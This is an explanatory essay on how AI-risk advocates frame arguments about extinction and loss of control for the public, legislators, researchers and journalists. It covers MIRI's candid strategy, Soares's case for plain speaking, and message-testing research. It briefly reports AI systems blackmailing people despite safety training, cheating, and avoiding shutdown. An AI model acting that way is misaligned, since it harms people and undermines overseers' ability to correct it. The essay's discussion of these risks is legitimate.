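# How advocates prepare for conversations about AI risk and choose how to frame it

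## What advocates are trying to explain, and to whom

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, campaigners and company executives believe that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. To act on that belief, they have to explain it to voters, legislators and their staff, sceptical colleagues, reporters and relatives, most of whom have never considered it. Since 2023, advocates have argued among themselves about what to say first in these conversations and how bluntly to say it.

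Advocates are trying to explain that companies are building toward AI more capable than people, that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably do what their makers intend, and that people could lose control of them or die as a result. In *How to discuss AI Risks*, the Center for AI Safety summarizes this for newcomers in two sentences, saying that many experts expect AI to be far smarter and more powerful than humans soon, and that there is a good chance people will not be able to control what it does.

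Listeners tend to doubt that nobody knows how to control such a system, because they assume engineers understand what they build. Engineers understand current AI only in part. They set up a vast network of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the outputs score well, so nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, likens the finished models to black boxes. A system that scores well in training may still have picked up aims that its makers did not want. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely by default "in the absence of specific countermeasures", even where the developers mean well. Short versions of the claim often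 omit the condition about countermeasures.

Advocates disagree considerably about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance above 90 per cent unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Most people who have signed public warnings have endorsed much weaker claims.

### The terms, and one fact in two frames

*Superintelligence* is AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future, even if people survive. Insiders use these terms freely, along with *alignment*, the problem of getting AI to pursue what its makers intend. The Center for AI Safety advises against most of this vocabulary in ordinary conversation and recommends "human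 extinction" and "keeping AIs under human control" instead.

A *frame* is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, which suggests what the problem is and what should be done. Two documents from the spring of 2023 show how framing can change whom readers blame and what law they want. Both start from the fact that a few companies were competing to train ever larger AI systems without any public say, and both object to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, described an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators can understand or reliably control. It located the danger in the machines, and its remedy was to pause training bigger ones. A few days later, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors replied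 through DAIR (2023), a research institute that studies harms from AI already in use. They called the race a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive". They located the problem in the companies' conduct, including their treatment of workers and their taking of other people's data, and their remedy was regulation to enforce transparency and accountability.

### Four audiences

The general public knows AI mainly from chatbots and the news and has no obligation to listen, so an advocate may get only a minute of their attention. Members of the public can vote, write to their representatives and talk to other people. MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024 relies on this, since elected officials want to please their constituents. The obstacle is often *salience*, meaning how high people rank an issue among the problems they think important. Someone can agree that AI might be catastrophic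 and still vote based on other issues, such as rent. Much of what advocates know about this audience comes from *message tests*, which are surveys or experiments that compare how people respond to different messages.

Legislators can change the law, but they have little time to study any one subject, so their staff do much of the reading. According to MIRI, some legislators lack the background to verify the claims or even to reason deeply about them. They turn to advisers, and MIRI most hopes to reach advisers with experience in national security. When listeners cannot check a claim, the *messenger*, the person or body they hear it from, matters a lot. Meetings with legislators also need an *ask*, the specific action that an advocate requests at the end of a conversation. The campaign group ControlAI has based much of its work on such briefings.

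AI researchers already know the technology, many hold a view on the risk, and some will argue for hours. They can take up safety research, sign statements and advise governments, but they can also tell a reporter that the advocates are wrong. MIRI values them because they are the most deeply persuaded once convinced, and because only they can hold its arguments to a high standard. In a useful conversation with a researcher, the advocate looks for a *crux*, a point that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Advocates disagree about how much effort this group deserves. In a footnote to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, a staff member dissented from the turn towards the public. She thought the more serious gap was the lack of technical arguments, ideally with experimental backing, for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies.

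MIRI's strategy treats journalists as a channel, alongside podcasts and opinion pieces, but they are also an audience, and often generalists with a deadline that afternoon. Reporters choose which sentence of an interview the public and legislators will read, and their editors choose the headline. An advocate giving an interview is therefore addressing the reporter, the public and legislators at once, without controlling what gets published.

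### Why the subject is hard to convey

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so advocates have no past disaster caused by one to point to and draw comparisons with other dangers instead. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, recalled that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and asked for the kind of discussion that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. These comparisons show that a society can fail to prepare for something experts foresaw, but they are not evidence that this particular danger is real. Demonstrations would be better evidence, but MIRI has declined to build any, partly because it thinks the capabilities it fears most cannot be shown until it is too late. Others point to milder precursors. The Center for AI Safety's guide mentions AI systems that have blackmailed people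 despite safety training, an example that advocates did not have in 2023.

Advocates also have to consider *inferential distance*, the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and the claim being made. Someone who has only used a chatbot for everyday tasks has to grant that machines could outdo people at nearly everything, and fairly soon, that training can instil aims nobody chose, that a capable system might resist correction and might not be simple to switch off, and that the outcome could be as bad as everyone dying. A researcher may already accept about half of these steps, while a newcomer has to be persuaded of each one. Doubt about any step is enough to lose the rest of the argument.

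Films and novels have given most people a picture of rebellious machines, which makes the idea of AI risk easy to grasp and easy to laugh off. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post on the blog AI Snake Oil, makes the link to science fiction in its title. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that many people had also kept their anxiety about AI to themselves for fear "of being branded Luddite scaremongers".

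Listeners cannot settle the matter by deferring to experts either, because the experts disagree. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member. The report links loss of control to systems that could evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Expert views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. MIRI does not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and does not think it needs to. An advocate who tells a legislator that "the experts agree" can therefore be contradicted by any expert who disagrees, so it is safer to say that "many leading experts are worried",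 which is true.

### From technical circles to public campaigns

Before 2022, advocates made few attempts to reach the public. An open letter in January 2015 drew some attention, but its signatories, who included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, asked mainly for research. MIRI's history is fairly typical. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They dropped that belief and turned to safety around 2003. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI spent most of the next two decades doing technical research and talking to people who might do more of it.

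OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "replace us" and loss of control of civilisation, but did not use the word "extinction". It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Musk and of Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Someone shared the text on social media before the embargo ended and, as the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) admits, pranksters added false names to the list.

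No pause followed. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate one and his main goal was to make people feel safe having the conversation. He considered the letter an overwhelming success by that measure. Looking back after a year, Aguirre (2024) found in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Governments had begun to act. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025), 28 countries had signed a declaration at a British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. It is impossible to say how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming and impressing the same officials at the same time.

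The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had refused to sign the letter, as Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn* noted. Two months later, several of them signed a starker one-sentence warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people signed at first, including Bengio, his fellow laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the prize with Bengio and Hinton, had not signed, and neither had any of Meta's leaders.

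Hendrycks explained the statement's brevity to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies, and said a menu of 30 proposals "dilutes the message". He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry figures who had voiced their worries only in private. But a statement that asks for nothing commits its signatories to very little, which is probably one reason executives who would not slow their own training runs could endorse it.

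The statement met immediate suspicion. The Los Angeles Times, in the rest of its headline for *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and an essay in Scientific American called wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography the real threat. Even so, the statement achieved much of what its organisers wanted. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, they had said they hoped to move the subject further into the *Overton window*, the range of positions people can hold publicly without seeming extreme. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the participants for their probability of doomsday. MIRI's chief executive, who attended, wrote that his organisation would not have predicted such a reception at the start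 of the year.

Organised campaigning grew from there. MIRI began 2024 with a communications team of two and made expanding it a major focus for the year. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A Future of Life Institute statement from September 2025 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. It has collected 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. Attention has not been steady, however. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* assumed that the public had moved on, but by September the Future of Life Institute was responding to world leaders' calls at the UN to rein in the superintelligence race.

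Advocates agree more on the danger than on how to talk about it. Those who favour *plain speaking* tell every audience, in ordinary words, that their main concern is extinction. Those who favour *tailoring* frame the risk around what a particular audience already cares about, such as jobs or national security. Supporters of the *incremental approach* ask for modest measures in terms that are already politically acceptable, and many would rather talk to specialists than to the public. Critics of all three approaches regard talk of extinction as hype, a distraction from present harms or manipulation.

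## The case for saying plainly that AI could cause extinction

The fullest case for speaking plainly is *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025). Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published it in June 2025, three months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He urged people who worry about AI to say what they actually believe, "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He thought many people in Washington who understood the danger raised milder concerns when they met with officials. He called this cowardly and thought it had probably done harm.

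### How the argument runs

Soares argues that listeners quickly notice whether a speaker is ashamed of an opinion and tend to treat the opinion accordingly. They are more likely to take extinction seriously if an advocate treats it as an obviously serious matter than if the advocate brings it up apologetically, which teaches them that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. Soares thinks advocates are entitled to this confidence because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the field's most-cited researchers have said there is a real problem. He suggests asking anyone who is dismissive what they know that those people don't.

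That question has limits. A commenter on the post pointed out that citing authorities can look suspicious when someone has asked for an explanation. It can also be hard to tell what the authorities believe. *The Problem*, a plain statement of the extinction argument, quotes two remarks by Geoffrey Hinton. In one, he says that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10 per cent. In the other, from April 2024, he says he actually thinks the risk is more than 50 per cent. The figures may cover different periods, but an official who had heard only the first would have a poor idea of what Hinton believes.

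Listeners also compare what advocates claim with what they ask for. Soares asks why advocates who really think everyone is going to die would put forward a bill that mainly requires annual safety reports, as he says California's vetoed SB 1047 did. Such a mismatch makes people suspect that the speaker doesn't believe the claim or wants something else. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei expected "powerful AI" within a year or two, yet proposed to begin with transparency rules and add binding ones later. Transformer considered this plan a reckless bet because a light transparency law had taken until September 2025 to pass, nearly three years after ChatGPT came out.

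Soares focuses mostly on substitute worries, the milder dangers that advocates raise instead of the one that frightens them. At a dinner in late 2024, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He already feared what the guests had avoided mentioning, that AI would improve itself into a superintelligence that wiped people out, and he thought this could start in as little as three years.

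Advocates who talk about another AI problem instead of extinction usually do so because they expect a better reception. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares argues that the reception is often worse. People argue badly for causes they consider secondary, and listeners conclude that they are confused or hiding something. The remedies also differ, since a law against deepfakes does little to stop a company from building superintelligence. And if superintelligence may be only a few years away, advocates have no time to start with more familiar problems and work up to it. In a comment under his 2025 post, Soares added that substituting other problems makes advocates less credible over time. An official who heard only about bioweapons this year may lose patience with an advocate who comes back next year to say that everyone is on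 course to die.

Job losses and bioterrorism are still real dangers, as Soares says. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #123*, agreed with most of the post but defended talking about ordinary dangers, which he does all the time. He asks only that speakers not hide their main worry. They can say that they fear superintelligence and that, even without it, AI will cause some more familiar harm. This takes one extra clause and answers most of Soares's objections, though not the one about time.

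### Courageous and evasive sentences

In the comments, Soares gave examples of courageous statements. One was calling the race towards superintelligence ridiculously risky and saying that humanity shouldn't be running it. Another was telling a listener, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." In a third, an imagined developer says that nobody should be allowed to race and that all AI companies should ideally close, but that he is building superintelligence anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares considered this statement courageous if it was true of the developer, though he thought the developer's conduct was a bit cowardly.

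Soares's examples of evasion are all statements that someone with milder worries could make honestly. Someone whose pressing fear is superintelligence says we can all agree that it would be bad if terrorists made bioweapons with AI. Someone who thinks the danger is substantial says that even a very small chance deserves attention because the consequences are so large, or that companies should manage their "tail risks". Soares asks speakers to name the key issue and say how dire they think it is, but he doesn't ask them to cause as much alarm as they can.

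Soares applies the test strictly. A commenter suggested saying that it is ridiculous for AI companies to have no constraints that might "help mitigate extreme risks from their work". Soares found even this cowardly. He thought "risks" describes remote possibilities, and that nobody in a car speeding towards a cliff would propose discussing gravity risks. By that standard, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which refers to "mitigating the risk of extinction", is also rather soft.

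Another commenter noticed that Soares wrote his courageous examples in the first person, while his evasive ones used wording that pressures the listener to agree ("we can all agree"). An advocate who says "I think" leaves the listener free to disagree.

Soares wants advocates to be courageous in what they say, but he grants that seeming arrogant or overconfident annoys people and can cause a backlash. He suggests politely telling a senator that they don't have to agree, but that this is the advocate's best understanding of the evidence. The advocate can offer to go through the reasons whenever the senator likes, and propose working together in the meantime where their interests overlap. Advocates who follow this advice can still cooperate on smaller measures, as long as they first say what they think the main problem is.

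### MIRI's strategy and what its team did

MIRI had committed to this approach a year earlier. In its May 2024 communications strategy, it said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier AI. It did not want a permanent ban, and said that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic. In the nearer term, it asked governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, controls and procedures they would need to halt dangerous development if they later decided to.

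MIRI's refusal to bargain follows from that objective. Legislators form coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI expected this process to weaken any law into an ineffective compromise. A partial law is better than none for most causes, but MIRI believes that anything less than a worldwide halt will fail to prevent human extinction. It therefore wants policymakers to understand that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children, because it thinks they won't pass strong enough laws otherwise. MIRI's more pragmatic allies have good reason to bargain if they think partial measures reduce the danger, so the disagreement depends largely on whether such measures help.

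Several people had advised Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, to be more diplomatic, stay well within the Overton window and save her credibility. She gave three reasons for declining:

- Many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic route, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI, so nobody was filling the candid role.
- Audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and know when someone is manipulating them.
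- The measures MIRI wants are so drastic that only the full message could motivate them.

She accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while, but expected its reputation for straight talk to survive. Her first reason justifies bluntness from one organisation among many, and it weakens as more organisations become blunt. In 2025 Soares went further and asked others in the policy world to speak the same way.

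MIRI was slow to put the strategy into practice. In early 2024 it hired two writers and a communications generalist. It planned to build lasting material, such as a website and books, then use interviews and social media to bring people to it. The team left protests to other groups and looked for a spokesperson besides Yudkowsky, who was already short of time. The new website missed its 2024 launch dates. The text was the hardest part, and staff made many false starts as they tried to make it approachable while meeting MIRI's strict standard of honesty.

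Staff agreed about the danger and the need for a halt but disagreed about the audience. Senior people knew the many ways clever insiders misread their arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences. Each group doubted the other's approach, and by spring 2024 Duleba had concluded that the split was a major obstacle to finishing anything. The team had decided to be candid but still had to choose which explanation to give. Duleba held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI risk, and a colleague tried out services for rapid message testing. Some of the team were disappointed by how little they published that year, and they resolved to publish sooner in 2025, even when the wording didn't fully satisfy them.

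### How good the evidence is

Soares's main evidence is how people responded to advance copies of the book. He thinks he and Yudkowsky approached only seven national-security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time, which Soares allowed might have been a polite refusal. He had expected much less support. People with only a slight connection to him and Yudkowsky also responded well, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry.

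Soares considered how selective this evidence was, and he reported the failures too. Cold emails to celebrities such as Oprah got few replies. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some officials praised the book privately, but no member of Congress who did so would yet praise it in public. These refusals matter a lot because legislators and AI researchers are two of the audiences that advocates most need to persuade. Seven is also a small number, and Soares doesn't explain how he chose the seven.

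People with reputations to protect put their names on a very blunt book, but some of them didn't say they accepted its conclusion. Soares printed six endorsements from people with careers in security or defence, which matches his count. Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to the US president, found "a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, said only that the book raised an incredibly serious issue that demands attention. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote the qualified statement. He was sceptical that the current path leads to extinction, but conceded that his doubt might be a failure of imagination and thought the proposals deserved serious consideration.

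Nobody sent a milder version of the book to a similar group either, so the endorsements can't show that bluntness worked better than tact. The readers also had a whole book of argument to consider, while an advocate may have only a minute to talk. Soares was promoting the book too, and the post ended by asking for pre-orders. A moderator who featured the post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, found the argument "only moderately convincing" because so much depended on how the authors had gathered the endorsements. Someone from the book's side replied that the endorsements would have been surprising even if the authors had cherry-picked them as hard as possible, because endorsements like these usually don't exist. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thought no serious person would engage with the subject, but a weaker argument for bluntness as a method.

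Some of the evidence Soares cites can be read either way. When an interviewer asked Vice President J.D. Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends took this to mean that Vance was intent on racing, but Soares thought he was engaging with the real problem.

It is even harder to tell how much bluntness helped because opinion may have shifted for other reasons, and nobody in the discussion had a way to separate the causes. A friend of Soares pointed out that courage working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023. A commenter who had co-written a report, mostly in 2023, recalled fierce resistance to the word "extinction" and even to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). By 2025, the commenter said, whole government offices took the subject seriously,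 and the biggest single cause was *Situational Awareness*, a widely read piece by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Another objection was that opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023. He thought that stories of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown had done at least as much as new capabilities to change opinion, and guessed that blunt advocates had done more of the persuading than cautious ones.

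The most telling evidence in the thread came from a commenter who had tried leading with other concerns. They had spent about a year at the campaign group PauseAI, expecting people who joined for other reasons to accept the extinction argument later, much as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but it drew no response. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The commenter now wants PauseAI to put extinction at the front of everything it does, including a protest about Google DeepMind breaking its safety commitments. They couldn't explain why the earlier approach failed, and another group might have had more success with the artists.

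### The book after publication

Before publication, MIRI described the book as its "major attempt" to warn policymakers and the public. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that MIRI was betting that people were sick of focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if someone made the case clearly. The book, released on 16 September 2025, sets out why AI is dangerous, tells a fictional story of how a disaster might happen, and then discusses what to do.

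That December, MIRI (2025) reported that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. It said that its meetings with policymakers were more productive than a year before, and that various members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, though how much action would follow "remains to be seen". These claims appeared in an appeal for donations, and MIRI did not name the members. Representative Brad Sherman publicly recommended the book, holding up a copy at a congressional hearing, but he had given a speech about superintelligence in 2007, so the book didn't convert him.

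A critic commenting on the online version of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* quoted at length from Clara Collier's review of the book in the magazine Asterisk, which the critic called "incisive". Collier granted, however, that the book was more up to date and accessible.

MIRI's claims for 2026 are mostly about reach. In March, MIRI (2026) reported Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions of the book, and Yudkowsky's appearance in *The AI Doc*, a documentary MIRI did not help produce. By June there were seven translations, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), and MIRI had drafted a sample treaty to show that governments could enact a global halt. Translations show that publishers expect people to read the book, but not whether it changes readers' minds. The closest thing to a measurement of that is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of 89 people who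 attended a Harvard event about the book.

### Replies from people who share the worry

Most of the objections to Soares's post came from people who also take the danger seriously. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that nobody should sound ashamed, but he thought it a mistake to act as if a belief were obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and they feel less free to ask why anyone would believe such a thing. He wanted speakers to state their concerns plainly and to signal which parts are harder to accept. In his own conversations, he tries to show that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the claim that an AI might want to take what belongs to us. He learned this partly from a blogger who criticised him for treating strange beliefs as obvious in a talk.

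Soares agreed that it is usually kind and helpful to keep track of what the other person believes, and said he wasn't asking anyone to fake certainty or condescend. He worried that insiders argue so much over whether the chance of catastrophe is 25 or 90 per cent that they answer with that uncertainty when an official asks how bad things look. He would rather they began with what both camps accept, which is that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Shlegeris doubted that arguing over the odds explained much, and said he knew of nobody who spoke weakly to officials for that reason. Soares also faced the objection that his dinner story showed which beliefs officials receive well, but little about how to voice them. The objection is fair, because the official had reached his view before any of the guests spoke.

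Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doesn't believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. But in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted, he strongly agreed with Soares about how people should voice their concerns. He thought speakers should find a position they have the courage to defend, then present it as sensible and without shame. That position could be that there is a real way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe and that society should do more about it. Shah wasn't convinced that people should always raise their concerns, only that they should do it this way once they had decided to. One reviewer of the book stated a more moderate view plainly. He rejected its claim that doom is nearly certain, but told readers that they were much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident.

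Soares warned advocates not to take this as permission to fall back on whatever claim is hardest to dispute, which is usually that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention. Another commenter had noted that people hear such pleas constantly and have learned to ignore them. Soares thought the plea also misrepresents the views of the people making it, since hardly anyone who has studied the question considers the chance small. Others pointed out exceptions, including the researcher Quintin Pope, whose estimate one of them recalled as about 1 per cent.

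The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted advocates to show more courage than Soares had asked for. He argued that advocates who say AI companies are endangering everyone's children, but won't call the people who work there evil, will seem not to mean it. Soares had made the same point about advocates who make small requests. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that such language did not make him want to talk to the people using it, and that radicals often set back their own causes. Soares, who moderated the thread, ruled that it was on topic to ask whether withholding the word "evil" is a failure of courage, but he discouraged debate over whether AI company employees actually are evil.

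A different commenter explained why someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent might honestly decline to say "this is ridiculous and should stop". At that risk, a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures worse, so the speaker has to specify what kind of stop they want. The commenter compared it to Iranian leftists who demanded the end of the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Someone replied that people with this view often tell outsiders that stopping is naive, and leave out that they would stop if they could. The commenter admitted doing this, and now tries to say more consistently that they wish people just wouldn't build it.

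## The case for starting from what the listener already cares about

Many advocates who share Soares's fears think he should start the conversation with something the listener already worries about and work towards the larger danger. Researchers who study warnings about health and environmental hazards give similar advice. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of a town that depends on its mine for income. A speaker who describes the mine's health risks without mentioning that income will sound like a sanctimonious outsider. The guide therefore tells speakers to find out what an audience is concerned about, how much technical detail it can use and what it can do about the problem.

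*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for starting from what people already care about when talking to them about AI. Its four authors work at the campaign agency Blue State, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which researches public attitudes to AI. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, but they don't think telling the public so will produce a movement.

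### Why lead with jobs and children

Their argument begins with the low priority the public gives AI. Most people want it regulated, but when Seismic surveyed five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions tend to decide it, and the technology lobby is strong. Advocates therefore need many people to care enough to act, and the authors think three years of prominent extinction warnings had not achieved this.

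They give three psychological reasons for the failure. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message or cling to what they already believe. People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic. People also engage best with things they can relate to their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

A parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, and recent news includes examples such as Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT. Google searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after the press reported on AI and suicide.

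The authors therefore advise campaigners to lead with jobs, children and relationships. Among Seismic's respondents, 57 per cent worried about jobs and 60 per cent about AI's effect on relationships. Once enough people demand action, legislators can respond with measures that go beyond the original complaint, such as safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators who had learned to audit chatbots could then audit more dangerous systems. The authors compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security became a single environmental agenda, though they call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction.

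### How well the psychology supports this

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which social psychologists developed in the 1980s. In a typical experiment, participants write about their own death and then judge someone who has criticised their country. Early studies found that thinking about death made participants harsher. But researchers at 21 laboratories found little or no effect when they tried to reproduce one well-known result for the Many Labs 4 project, published in 2022. Defenders of the theory disputed the analysis. Even if the effect is real, judging a critic harshly is very different from ignoring a warning about AI, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence about AI messages.

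Their own figures also fit the theory badly. They report that in various polls about 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, roughly as many as worry about jobs. These people don't seem to be refusing to think about the danger, and may just have more pressing problems.

The authors cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilising the public, so they also have to explain why it worked. They answer that nuclear war wasn't abstract to viewers, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. This is reasonable, but it suggests that the obstacle is abstraction rather than reminders of death.

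Exponential growth bias has much better support. Since the 1970s, experimenters have found that even highly educated people greatly underestimate how fast something will compound. It is less clear how much this matters in a conversation about AI. Listeners may need to understand compounding to believe that superintelligence is two years away, but not to believe that companies shouldn't build something they can't control. The bias should also make people underestimate how quickly AI could take their jobs.

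The self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they have related it to themselves, is also well established. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this finding about memory to caring about a message and then acting on it, which the memory experiments didn't measure.

They also rely on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This probably explains part of the reaction to Raine's death. The authors acknowledge that it also leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. The rise in searches is weak evidence of lasting concern, since people often look up whatever is in the news. The authors' message test, in which jobs and children did best and extinction did worst, supports their advice more directly than any of the psychology.

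### Whom the campaigners should address

Trippenbach and colleagues propose focusing on people who are worried about AI and likely to act. To find them, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents answered 15 questions by placing themselves on a scale between two opposing statements.

Answers to such questions overlap, so the analysts used principal component analysis, which combines correlated answers into a smaller set of uncorrelated scores. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a blend of bell-shaped clusters:

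p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Σₖ)

Here x is a respondent's set of scores, p(x) is how densely respondents gather around that point, and πₖ is the share of people in cluster k. N is the bell-shaped distribution, with centre μₖ and spread Σₖ. The model gives each respondent a probability of belonging to each cluster, and the analysts assigned each person to the most likely one. They chose 20 clusters using a standard score that improves with better fit and worsens with more parameters.

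Five clusters combined particular concern about AI, or a feeling that it threatened their work, with a greater readiness to take civic action. The authors concentrate on two of these:

- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are well educated, follow the news and protest far more than average. They use AI enthusiastically, but they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that it could soon do almost everything in their job.
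- **World Guardians**, an estimated 31.2 million people, are older, more affluent and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions. They worry less about their own jobs than about future generations, and 60 per cent of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

A campaign that needs volunteers quickly would do well to start with these groups, but they don't fit the rest of the argument very closely. The paper traces much of the hostility to AI to poorer people who feel that the system works against them, while both recommended groups are fairly comfortable. World Guardians also already see AI as adding to older threats to humanity, for instance through its use in warfare, so an advocate may not need to approach them through jobs or chatbots at all. The paper breaks down its message test by age, sex, vote and other characteristics, but not by cluster, so it doesn't show that either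 group prefers messages about the nearer harms.

### Tailoring by politics, faith and profession

Other advocates choose a frame based on the listener's politics. Public First, a political network that supports AI safeguards and has funding from Anthropic, did this in its early advertising for the 2026 elections. In Tennessee, it promoted Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill on children's online safety, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). In Nebraska, its Republican arm backed Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips.

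National security is a good frame for AI risk, because defence officials already plan for unlikely disasters and accept strict controls on dangerous technology. But the same frame can also support arguments against such controls. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a rival network funded by investors and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presents rapid development and light regulation as crucial to the race against China. An advocate who has persuaded a senator that America's rivals mustn't get ahead in AI may find it harder to persuade the same senator that American companies should slow down.

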